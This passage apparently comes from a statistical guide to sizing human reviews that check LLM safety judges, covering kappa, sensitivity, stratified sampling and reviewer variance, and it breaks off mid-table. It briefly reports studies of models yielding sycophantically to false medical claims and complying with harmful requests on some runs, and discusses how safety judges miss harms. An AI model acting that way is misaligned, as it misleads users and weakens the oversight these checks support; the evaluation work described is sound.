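The other limit is that all of these studies estimated a single overall figure and judged a design only by its error on that figure. Morikawa and colleagues warn that this can leave few labels for groups that matter for safety or fairness but carry little weight in the average. They recommend combining their method with a minimum quota per group.

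### Choosing a split by purpose

An equal split is best for comparing categories if outcomes vary equally within each, because it minimises the total variance of the differences between all pairs. Small samples still give imprecise comparisons. With 13 reviews per MemeSafetyBench task, the margin of error on the difference between two large tasks is about 38 percentage points at *p* = 0.5. Merging the tasks into ten kinds of harm and a harmless group would allow 35 reviews per group and reduce the margin to about 23 points. That is still wide, so a precise comparison needs more reviews or fewer categories.

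**For one overall figure**, it makes sense to divide the reviews in proportion to the weight the figure gives each category. This means proportional allocation for the whole-dataset rate and an equal split for the equal-category average. Adjusting for differences in spread makes sense only if there is good evidence for them, such as a large pilot or earlier human labels. If anyone is likely to ask about individual categories too, a minimum of about five reviews per category is worth adding and takes little extra effort.

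The best split for finding the judge's errors depends on where they might be. Suppose the judge is wrong on 3 of the 15 social engineering guides, or on 2% of the 13,961 toxic comments. The table shows the chance that reviewers would see at least one of those errors.

| Design | 3 errors in 15 social engineering guides | 2% errors in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0% | 89% |
| Five per task, rest proportional | 74% | 76% |
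| Smallest sum of the two variances | 92% | 73% |
| Equal | 100% | 23% |

The equal split is best at finding a weakness in only one small task. It would probably miss the problem with toxic comments, even though that problem involves about 280 wrong labels, compared with 3 in the small task. A compromise between the splits is safer when reviewers have no strong suspicion about where the faults are.

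Reviewers looking for faults can also pick suspicious items by hand, such as responses on which two judges disagree. They should leave those items out of the agreement rate, because a hand-picked item has no known chance of selection and so no valid sampling weight.

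## How many human reviews does it take to check an automatic judge?

The standard sample-size formula works for estimating an LLM judge's agreement rate, because every reviewed item counts towards that rate. But the agreement rate counts all mistakes equally, whereas missing harmful responses makes a model look safer than it is and flagging harmless ones makes it look more dangerous. Measuring these two errors separately can take ten times as many reviews, because only some of the reviewed items can be used to measure each one.

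### Sensitivity, false positives and precision

Suppose the judge's task is to flag harmful responses, and take the human labels as correct.

- Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

A judge's false-negative rate is the share of violations it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how time framing and language affect model safety, divided both by the total number of responses instead. Its judge matched human labels on 234 of 270 responses, missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms, which the study reports as a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. The reported precision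 of 94.4% implies that there were about 195 violations and 75 harmless responses, so the judge missed about 13% of the violations and flagged about 13% of the harmless responses.

### Why 93% agreement can be good or poor

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept the same overall rate of positive labels but assigned them at random. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write bug-finding programs, the judge labelled 334 of 600 items positive and the human majority labelled 332 positive. Chance agreement is therefore (334/600 × 332/600) + (266/600 × 268/600) = 0.506. Actual agreement was 92.67%, so kappa is (0.9267 − 0.5060)/(1 − 0.5060) = 0.852.

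The labels in that example were split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. In the table, agreement stays at 93% while harmful responses become rarer. In each row, the judge and the human label the same share of responses harmful, so half of the mismatches are missed harms and half are false alarms.

| Share of responses that are harmful | Chance agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
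| 50% | 50% | 0.86 | 93% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.78 | 83% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.61 | 65% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.26 | 30% |

In the last row, the judge misses 70% of the harmful responses and still agrees with the human 93% of the time. A judge that never flagged anything would agree 95% of the time, with a kappa of zero. An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge misses most of the harmful responses. For example, the 31 mismatched safety labels in Deng and colleagues' audit of DailySafe could be mostly missed dangers or mostly false alarms.

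Kappa also depends on the mix of labels, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with 93% sensitivity and a 7% false-positive rate has a kappa of 0.86 if half the responses are harmful and 0.54 if 5% are. Its precision falls from 93% to 41%, so most of its flags are false alarms in the second case.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, reports kappa because it handles class imbalance robustly. Kappa is robust in that a judge can't earn a high score by always giving the common label, but kappas still aren't comparable between samples with different mixes of labels. Across the study's judges and seven criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, and some of that range may come from how often each criterion applied.

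An equal split across categories can therefore change kappa by changing the proportion of harmful responses. For example, a dataset of 10,000 responses might have 9,000 in one category, where 2% are harmful, and the other 1,000 spread across nine small categories, where 40% are harmful. Harmful responses would make up 5.8% of the dataset but 36% of an equally split sample. For the judge with 93% sensitivity and a 7% false-positive rate, kappa would be about 0.57 on the dataset and 0.85 on the sample, even though agreement would be 93% on both.

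The effect on MemeSafetyBench's task-completion labels is probably small. Harmless tasks are 7.6% of the dataset but 13% of the 390 reviews, and models complete them far more often. If the completion rates are those Lee and colleagues report for Qwen-2.5-VL-32B with memes, and don't vary between tasks of the same kind, the share of completed tasks would be 24% in the full dataset and 28% in the reviews.

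### When harmful responses are rare

WildGuard flagged about 9% of Qwen-2.5-VL-32B's responses to harmful instructions with memes. If 9% of the responses in a random sample of 390 are harmful, only about 35 reviews can be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it catches. With 35 reviews, the margin of error is about 17 points at *p* = 0.5. If the judge caught 32 of the 35, the Wilson interval would run from 78% to 97%.

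The planned number of reviews for a given margin of error is the usual sample size divided by the share of items that count toward the estimate. The table shows the results for a 5-point margin, assuming *p* = 0.5, a very large dataset, 9% of responses harmful and 10% flagged.

| Figure | Reviews that count | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | all | 385 |
| False-positive rate | harmless responses (91%) | 423 |
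| Precision | flagged responses (10%) | 3,842 |
| Sensitivity | harmful responses (9%) | 4,269 |

Guessing correctly that sensitivity is about 90% would reduce the last figure to roughly 1,540.

Severe harms are rarer still. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on medical AI systems, chose its judge partly for sensitivity to severe harm. It split 300 expert-labelled items in half to test whether the ranking of judges held up. Even if a third of the 150 items in each half were severe, each sensitivity estimate would be based on only 50 cases, with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

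### Sampling by the judge's verdict

The usual remedy is to stratify by the judge's verdict, for example by giving half the reviews to flagged responses and half to the rest. Because this split is equal, the results need sampling weights.

Suppose a judge flags 5,000 of 50,000 responses as harmful, and reviewers check 195 from each group. They confirm that 156 of the flagged responses are harmful and find 4 harmful ones among the unflagged. In the sample, the judge caught 156 of 160 harmful responses, or 97.5%. But each flagged response in the sample represents about 26 in the dataset, and each unflagged one represents about 231. Across the whole dataset, the judge therefore caught an estimated 4,000 harmful responses and missed 923, which gives a sensitivity of 81%.

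Raw agreement in this sample is 89%, while the weighted rate is 96%. Wang and colleagues likewise had to adjust MUSE's agreement rate because they had sampled by verdict.

Splitting the sample evenly between flagged and unflagged responses gives a much more accurate estimate of precision. With 195 flagged responses, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 13 for the 39 or so in a random sample of 390. The estimate of sensitivity is less accurate, with a margin of about 15 points compared with 12 for the random sample. This uncertainty comes mostly from the harmful responses the judge missed, which are all among the unflagged responses. The random sample would contain about seven of them, while the even split contains four.

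If reviewers label only the responses a judge flagged, they can measure how often its flags were wrong but not how many harmful responses it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) labelled only the responses flagged by a first judge in its large audit of safety judges. It did this to save effort, since most attacks on models fail and most unflagged responses are plain refusals.

### Using scores to find the misses

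A judge's numerical score can help, because missed cases tend to score just below the threshold. The Reserve Bank of Australia tested this for a language model that identifies paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with businesses. Its paper *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) explains that the model flags only 7% of paragraphs at a threshold of 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 flagged ones.

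The researchers simulated a population of 400,000 paragraphs in ten score bands. They compared 600 random draws with 60 draws from each band, weighted by band size, and repeated both 1,000 times.

| Measure | True value | Typical error, random sample | Typical error, 60 per band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.950 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Precision | 0.908 | 0.045 | 0.036 |

The paper labels these errors as variances, but their size matches standard deviations. A random sample would need about 3,500 reviews to estimate sensitivity as precisely as the banded sample does.

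That gain depends on low-scoring paragraphs hardly ever being about wages, an assumption the researchers based on spot checks. The lowest band holds about 70% of the paragraphs and gets 60 reviews, so each review there represents nearly 4,700 paragraphs. If reviewers found one wage paragraph in that band, estimated sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 81%. The same problem could occur in a safety dataset if the judge gives very low scores to one kind of harmful content.

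Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested a related design on search results in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (ECIR 2026). Three language models graded how relevant documents were to a query. The researchers grouped the grades by value, sometimes also by the model's probability for the grade, and sampled each group in proportion to its size. They added human labels one at a time until the margin of error fell to 0.05.

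The model's grade was the best single predictor of whether the model was right. Grouping by grade and probability reduced the number of labels needed by up to about 85%, from 824 to 115, when estimating the average gap between the model's grade and the human's.

The savings were much smaller for kappa, at most about 20%. On one of the three collections, stratified sampling needed more labels than random sampling, in one case 3,025 instead of 1,298. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the models grading over 85% of the documents as irrelevant, which put nearly everything in one stratum. Some estimates there were also inaccurate. One model's true kappa was 0.21, but its estimates with three strata averaged 0.13 over ten runs, a larger error than the planned margin. Safety judges often produce a similarly uneven split, so the 85% saving is a poor guide to how many labels a check of kappa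 on rare harms would need.

### Choosing a sample size for kappa

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, studied medical sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false medical claim. An LLM judge labelled 1.2 million trials. To choose the size of the human check, the researchers used a formula from the statistician Alan Cantor. It gives the number of items needed to show that kappa exceeds a minimum κ₀ if its true value is κ₁:

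*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × *P*₀(1 − *P*₀) / ( (κ₁ − κ₀)² × (1 − *P*ₑ)² )

Here *P*ₑ is chance agreement and *P*₀ is the agreement rate that corresponds to κ₀. The *z* values set the acceptable risks of a false positive finding and of missing a real one. Ping and colleagues chose κ₀ = 0.60 and κ₁ = 0.80. They balanced the judge's verdicts so that *P*ₑ = 0.5, which makes *P*₀ = 0.8. With a 5% risk of each error, the formula gives 173 items.

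They multiplied this number by a design effect of 3.35 because the sample had 48 items for each of ten medical questions, and items about the same question tend to resemble one another. They also multiplied by 0.75 because averaging two raters' kappas reduces the variance. The result was 435, and they planned for 480, with 6 items in each of 80 strata. The strata were the combinations of the ten questions, two conversation formats, two conditions for access to the correct answer, and the judge's two verdicts.

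Balancing the verdicts reduces the number of reviews needed. Before the adjustments, the formula gives 173 items for a balanced sample, compared with about 1,100 if only 5% of labels were positive. But the kappa from a balanced sample describes a population in which half the verdicts are positive, whereas the judge found sycophancy in only 4.65% of trials.

With balanced verdicts, the published kappa of 0.866 means the judge and the human labels agreed on about 93% of items and disagreed on about 32 items. The table shows what kappa would be at the rate the judge actually gives each verdict, if the items with each verdict were drawn at random from all trials with that verdict.

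| Location of the 32 mismatches | Sensitivity | Kappa over all trials |
|---|---|---|
| All among "sycophantic" verdicts | 100% | 0.92 |
| Half in each group | 40% | 0.53 |
| All among "not sycophantic" verdicts | 27% | 0.38 |

The 0.866 is compatible with every row. If half the mismatches were missed cases, the true rate of sycophancy would be about 11%, more than double the published rate. Publishing the number of mismatches for each verdict would settle this without any new reviews. The check would still be limited to 10 of the 500 medical questions.

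A deliberately mixed sample can also make a judge look worse than it is. *AURA-Eval* checked the safety verdicts of LLM judge panels against human labels on 84 agent actions, chosen to include unanimous, majority and split votes. The panel's verdict matched the human label on 66 of them (78.6%), with a Wilson interval of 68.7% to 86.0%.

Agreement was 97.4% where the panel was unanimous, which implies about 62% where it was not. If 80% of all the panel's verdicts were unanimous, the weighted agreement rate would be about 90%, which is outside the published interval. That interval covers only chance variation between samples with the same mix of easy and hard cases as the original.

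### Comparing two judges or detecting a change

Checking whether a sample is large enough to distinguish two judges requires a power calculation. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Both judges should label the same items, so that one set of human labels serves for both. Items on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to separate them. If *d* is the share of items on which exactly one judge matches the human, and δ is the difference between their agreement rates, the number of items needed is roughly

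*n* = ( 1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²) )² / δ²

With *d* = 10%, this gives 312 items for a 5-point difference and 870 for a 3-point difference. If judges with 93% and 88% agreement were tested on separate samples, each would need about 536 items, for a total of about 1,072 human labels.

In the MemeSafetyBench check, o4-mini matched the annotator on 17 more items than gpt-4o-mini did. If the two judges were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even if they never made a mistake on the same item. The 390 reviews were enough to tell the two judges apart, but could easily be too few to detect a gap of 2 or 3 percentage points.

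The same reasoning applies to detecting a change in one judge. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning alters a judge's verdicts. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers measured this "jitter" and looked for changes beyond it. With a jitter rate of *p*₀ and an excess of δ, their formula is

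*n* = ( 1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√((*p*₀ + δ)(1 − *p*₀ − δ)) )² / δ²

With 5% jitter, detecting a 5-point excess takes 185 items, and detecting a 3-point excess takes 477. Weng and colleagues tested their main judge on 500 items and most of the others on 200, so the 200-item tests could have missed a 3-point excess.

The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had an excess of 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The other three small judges had excesses of 3.5 to 7.6 points. For two of them, moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning had the largest effect, up to 9.1 points. A human check of a judge therefore applies to the policy wording it used, and rewording the prompt is a reason to test again.

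### Does agreement carry over to other models?

The agreement rate can change from model to model even if the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate do not. Suppose a judge catches 70% of harmful responses and flags 3% of harmless ones. WildGuard classified 9% of Qwen-2.5-VL-32B's responses to harmful instructions with memes as harmful, and 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. If those rates are right, this judge would agree with humans on about 95% of Qwen's responses but only 77% of LLaVA's. The high agreement on Qwen would hide the judge's low sensitivity because there were few harmful responses to miss.

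A judge's error rates can also change from model to model, because models write differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels on responses from four models under several kinds of attack. On responses to plain harmful requests, the same judge's accuracy differed by more than ten points between two of the models. Accuracy also varied by category of harm, which is a reason to include several categories in a check.

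The judges in that audit did little better than chance, but the labelled set left out many easy cases. It included only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals, and the researchers then balanced harmful and harmless cases. The audit is good evidence that validation on easy cases may not carry over to attacks, but weaker evidence about a judge's accuracy on ordinary benchmark output.

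The safest approach is to include every model in the check. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored 48 outputs from each model, spread equally over bands of two scores. The judge's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 across models and test conditions. This suggests that the judge's reliability transfers between those models, but sampling equally from each band gave a higher share of extreme cases than the models normally produce, so kappa on ordinary output could differ.

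Dividing MemeSafetyBench's 390 reviews among its 14 models would give about 28 each. That is enough to detect a judge that fails badly on one model, but at 93% agreement the margin of error per model would be about 9 points. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate unstated needs, had only about four reviewed items for each combination of model and test condition. Its developers say this is too few to estimate kappa for each model, and they limit their claim to comparisons of overall pass rates.

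## What changes when reviewers disagree or the model's answers vary?

The sample-size formula accounts only for sampling error, so it assumes that the human labels are correct and the model's responses are fixed. But two careful reviewers can label the same response differently, and a model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Only some of this variation averages out over many items.

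### Variation between and within items

Suppose a large pool of qualified reviewers could label every item, and let *x* be the share of them who would say yes to a given item. In a clear case *x* is close to 0 or 1, and in a borderline case it is close to 0.5. The aim is to estimate the average of *x* over all items. If we draw *n* items from a large population and *K* reviewers at random for each one, the variance of the estimate is

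(*V*between + *V*within/*K*) / *n*

*V*between is the variance of *x* across items. *V*within is the average of *x*(1 − *x*), the variance among labels for the same item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for repeated answers from a language model, and it works the same way for repeated labels from people. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also splits up the variance of benchmark results.

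For example, suppose half of the items would each get a yes from 90% of reviewers, and the other half would each get a yes from 10%. The average is 50%, *V*between is 0.4² = 0.16, and *V*within is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Items | Reviewers per item | Total labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 1 | 390 | 5.0 points |
| 195 | 2 | 390 | 6.4 points |
| 130 | 3 | 390 | 7.5 points |
| 390 | 2 | 780 | 4.5 points |
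| 780 | 1 | 780 | 3.5 points |

Even an unlimited number of reviewers for the same 390 items would leave a margin of 4.0 points. For a fixed number of labels, one reviewer per item gives the most precise average if there are enough items and every label costs the same.

The two variances in the example add up to 0.25, which is *p*(1 − *p*) at *p* = 0.5. For any yes-or-no label, they add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the standard margin already includes random disagreement if a different, randomly chosen reviewer labels each item.

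This no longer holds with the finite population correction, which should shrink only the variance between items. If the items in a 15-item task were as disputable as those in the example, the real margin for 13 reviews would be about 18 points instead of 10. Labelling all 15 items once would still leave a margin of 15 points instead of zero. After that, only adding reviewers would reduce the margin, and three per item would bring it down to about 9 points.

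### Errors that more items don't fix

When one person labels everything, that person's habits affect every label. A reviewer who counts half-finished answers as completed tasks will probably do so throughout the sample.

Suppose such a habit raises the measured rate by 3 points. With 390 items and a rate near 50%, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate about 78% of the time. With 3,900 items, it would contain the true rate only about 4% of the time, because it would be much narrower but still centred 3 points too high.

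In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern with LLM judges. Three judges labelled 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, while differences between items within a harm category accounted for 20.8%. Averaging over three judges and three wordings of the judge's prompt would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Three judges are too few to show how much judges vary in general, but judge-related variation remained the largest source of variance when Messing left out any one judge. Human reviewers may vary more or less than these models did.

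Adding reviewers helps only if their labeling habits differ. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) cites research that links disagreement to raters' age, gender, race, education and political leaning. Ten reviewers with similar backgrounds may therefore share an error that averaging their labels can't remove.

### More items or more reviewers per item?

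A group from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology has studied how to divide a labelling budget. In the blog post *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare this to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, which gives an overall sense of quality, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals, which gives a better picture of each dish.

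*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator because hardly any real dataset has enough labels per item. For each simulated item, the simulator draws a probability for every possible label from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. It uses these probabilities to generate both the human labels and model A's answers, so model A imitates the human raters perfectly. Model B's probabilities include some random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of human labels that showed a statistically significant difference between A and B.

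The totals tested ranged from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The table gives the results with 30% noise in model B. It lists the number of raters per item that gave the strongest evidence at the smallest sufficient total.

| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority vote | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (107,620 social media comments) | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
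| DICES (350 chatbot conversations rated for safety) | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| D3code (4,554 items rated for offensiveness in 21 countries) | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Jobs, question 1 (2,000 tweets about work) | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
| Jobs, question 3 (the same tweets) | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

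Every dataset had at least one measure for which 1,000 labels or fewer were enough. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and the humans' shares for each label. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model calls it toxic in 90% of its answers, the majority label is the same, but the shares differ by 0.3 on "toxic" and 0.3 on "not toxic", for a total variation of 0.6. A single rater's label can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split, so this measure needs many raters per item.

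Accuracy against the majority vote doesn't depend on the size of the majority, so extra raters add little once the majority is clear. They can even make the models harder to tell apart, because with more answers per item, random noise is less likely to change model B's majority label, and B's score catches up with A's. More items make the comparison more stable.

Checking how often an LLM judge matches a human label is closer to the accuracy case, which favours one reviewer per item and more items. Many raters per item make sense for testing whether a judge reflects how divided people are about, say, an offensive joke.

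The figure of 1,000 labels is a poor guide to the size of a category-based review. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover about eight comments, too few to include one item from each of MemeSafetyBench's 30 tasks. The figure is also based on detecting a fairly large simulated difference between two models, and the researchers had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected labels. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the strongest evidence of a difference, total variation did best with only one to eight raters per item on these five datasets.

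An earlier paper from the group reported a much higher total. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024, presented at a conference in 2026), Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated ratings on a numerical scale and found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in mean absolute error (the average gap between the model's and the humans' mean ratings) took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels. When the measure was the number of items on which one model beats the other, adding items helped more than adding raters per item, because small changes in an item's average rating seldom change which model wins. The two papers simulated different kinds of ratings and different gaps between models, so neither total is a general standard.

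### When the same prompt gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how this randomness affects refusals. Four small open models each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. LLM judges labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

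For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label over all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The table also compares one and three runs with the majority over five runs at the same temperature.

| Runs | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

These percentages are slightly generous, since the runs being tested also helped to determine the majority.

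A mismatch on 7.5% of prompts shifts the overall refusal rate by less than 7.5 points, because some prompts switch from refusal to compliance and others switch the other way. One run per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model refuses at that setting.

More runs can reduce the random error in that estimate only up to a limit. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that differences between items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in models' scores on a coding benchmark. Even unlimited runs would therefore narrow the margin of error by only 3% to 23%. These percentages may differ for safety prompts.

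Repeated runs help more when two models answer the same prompts, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem, two models typically have to differ by 8 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging over many runs reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

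The majority label can also be the wrong measure of safety. If a model complies with a dangerous request on one run in ten, the majority label is a refusal, but a user who keeps trying will probably succeed. A single run would miss that failure 90% of the time, and five runs would miss it 59% of the time. Among the 454 combinations of model and prompt in which Larsen saw any full compliance, an expected 69% would produce it within five attempts. To find out whether a request ever works, evaluators should run it several times and count even one compliance as a failure.

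The number of runs needed also depends on the category. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The categories came from keyword matching, so their boundaries are rough. Still, using the same number of runs for every prompt would probably give too few for copyright and more than necessary for self-harm.

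Some of the apparent variation comes from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled identical responses differently in 3.6% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.4% of pairs from Llama. When a human checks an LLM judge, both label the same saved response, so variation in the model's answers can't cause them to disagree. A new run could still produce responses that are harder or easier to judge.

### Reviewer habits in an equally split sample

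With 13 items per category, a reviewer's handling of one kind of borderline response can determine the result. Lee and colleagues instructed their single annotator to judge ambiguous cases by what "a typical user would objectively expect". If four of a task's 13 responses depended on that judgment, a different reading of the rule could change the task's completion rate by 31 percentage points.

The overall average also depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose reviewers' habits shift the rates they measure, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table gives the margin of error for MemeSafetyBench's equal-category average at *p* = 0.5, without the finite population correction.

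| Reviewers sharing the 390 items equally | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 points |
| 3 | 7.5 points |
| 30 | 5.3 points |

It is better to spread each task's items over several reviewers, so that a strict reviewer affects all tasks about equally. If thirty reviewers each took one task, nobody could separate differences between tasks from differences between reviewers, and the reviewers of the two largest tasks would determine 55% of the weighted whole-dataset rate.

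The closest evidence on having one group of reviewers per category comes from Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Their earlier simulations had treated labels on different items as independent, but in the Toxicity dataset the same raters labelled whole batches of 20 comments. When the new simulation preserved these batches, the number of labels needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. The simulation tried only a few totals, so the true increase for accuracy could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. More labels are needed because one rater's labels within a batch all reflect that rater's habits, so they provide less information than labels from 20 different people.

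### Double review and specialists

To measure agreement without doubling the work, a second reviewer can label a random subset of the items. Three items from each MemeSafetyBench task would add 90 labels to the 390. If the two reviewers agreed on 90% of them, the margin of error on the agreement rate would be about 6 points. Three items are far too few to measure agreement within one task.

The result would help interpret the judge's score. If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rate and agree 90% of the time, each is wrong on about 5% of items. A perfect judge would then match either reviewer about 95% of the time, and gpt-4o-mini's 93% agreement would correspond to a true accuracy of about 98%. But if the judge and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's true accuracy could be below 93%.

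Some projects use the overlap to train reviewers. For *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), a safety benchmark for vision-language models, all annotators first labelled the same 100 responses. They discussed the results with the researchers, who revised the safety explanations until every pair of annotators agreed on at least 90% of the responses. Annotators may agree more often on items they have discussed than on new ones.

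*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used multiple annotators for the evaluation set, where errors would matter most. At least three people labelled each of its 1,200 comments, while the 3,800 training comments got one label each. An expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators were unanimous. Items on which the first reviewers disagree are therefore good candidates for another opinion.

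Specialists may be necessary for categories such as chemical weapons or medical advice, where a general reviewer can't tell whether instructions would work. But specialists don't always agree more with other reviewers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had three people relabel texts from published studies. It found no systematic evidence that they disagreed more with the original annotators or subject specialists than with one another. This is weak evidence against using specialists, because the three often disagreed with one another and the tasks weren't technical safety judgments.

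If a specialist reviews only one category, a worse result in that category may reflect the specialist's stricter standards rather than a worse model or judge. To estimate the difference in standards, the specialist could label some items from other categories, and a general reviewer could label some of the specialist's items. Where they disagree on a technical point, the specialist's label should normally stand.

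## Can automatic scores reduce the number of human reviews?

Automatic scores can reduce the number of human reviews needed to estimate what people would find if they labelled every item, such as how often a model completes harmful requests. An LLM judge can score every response cheaply, and evaluators can use the scores before sampling, to sort responses into strata, or afterwards, to correct the estimate from human labels. Either use can save many reviews if the scores correlate well with human labels, but in the most careful comparison so far, combining them saved hardly more than stratifying alone.

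Lee and colleagues had a different goal for their 390 reviews of MemeSafetyBench. They wanted to find out how often the judge was right, and automatic scores help much less with that.

### Two ways to use the scores

Responses with similar scores tend to get similar human labels. If evaluators divide the responses into bands by score and review the same fraction of each band, the sample can't end up with too many likely violations by chance. The scores affect only which responses people review, and the estimate is still a weighted average of human labels.

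A correction adjusts the human rate for any difference between the scores of the reviewed responses and those of all responses:

corrected rate = *p̂* + *b*(*J* − *j*)

Here *p̂* is the human rate in the sample, *J* is the judge's average score over all responses, *j* is its average over the reviewed ones, and *b* sets the strength of the correction. A yes-or-no verdict counts as a score of 1 or 0.

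Suppose a judge flags 10% of 10,000 responses as harmful. Reviewers label a random 200 and find 22 harmful ones (11%), while the judge flagged 25 of the same 200 (12.5%). The sample has a higher share of flagged responses than the full dataset, so the reviewers' 11% is probably too high. With *b* = 1, the corrected rate is 11% + (10% − 12.5%) = 8.5%. This equals the judge's 10% minus the 1.5 points by which its rate exceeded the reviewers' rate in the sample.

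The corrected rate is unbiased even if the judge's scores are inaccurate or random, as long as *b* doesn't depend on the sampled labels. Over repeated random samples, the average of *j* is *J*, so the average correction is zero.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose 8% of responses are harmful and the judge flags 10%. Correcting with *b* = 1 cuts the variance by 46% if the judge catches seven of every eight harmful responses, but more than doubles it if the judge flags responses at random.

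The best *b* is the covariance of the human labels and the scores, divided by the variance of the scores. For the good judge above, it is 0.69, which would cut the variance by 58%. But if evaluators estimate *b* from the human labels, the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies, and with few labels the estimate adds noise. Evaluators can avoid both problems by setting *b* to 1 or taking it from earlier data.

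In a stratified sample, evaluators correct each stratum separately and weight the results by the strata's shares of the dataset, as before:

Σ *W*ₕ( *p̂*ₕ + *b*ₕ(*J*ₕ − *j*ₕ) )

### How many reviews can a judge save?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a sample-size formula for this kind of correction. An LLM judge first rates all *N* items, then people rate a random subset of *n*. The variance of the estimate is what it would be if people had rated every item, plus a penalty for the items they didn't rate. The penalty is smaller when the judge's ratings predict the human ones well.

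If *n*₀ is the number of reviews needed without a judge and ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the predictions, solving Kim's equation for *n* gives

*n* = *n*₀(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²*n*₀/*N*)

In Kim's example, a study needs *n*₀ = 200 human reviews without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. Even if the judge rates more items, the number can't fall below *n*₀(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

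The agreement rate alone doesn't determine how many human reviews a judge can replace. The table covers a judge that agrees with humans on 93% of 50,430 responses and makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms. It shows how many human reviews the formula requires with this judge to match the precision of 385 reviews without one.

| Share of responses that are harmful | ρ² | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
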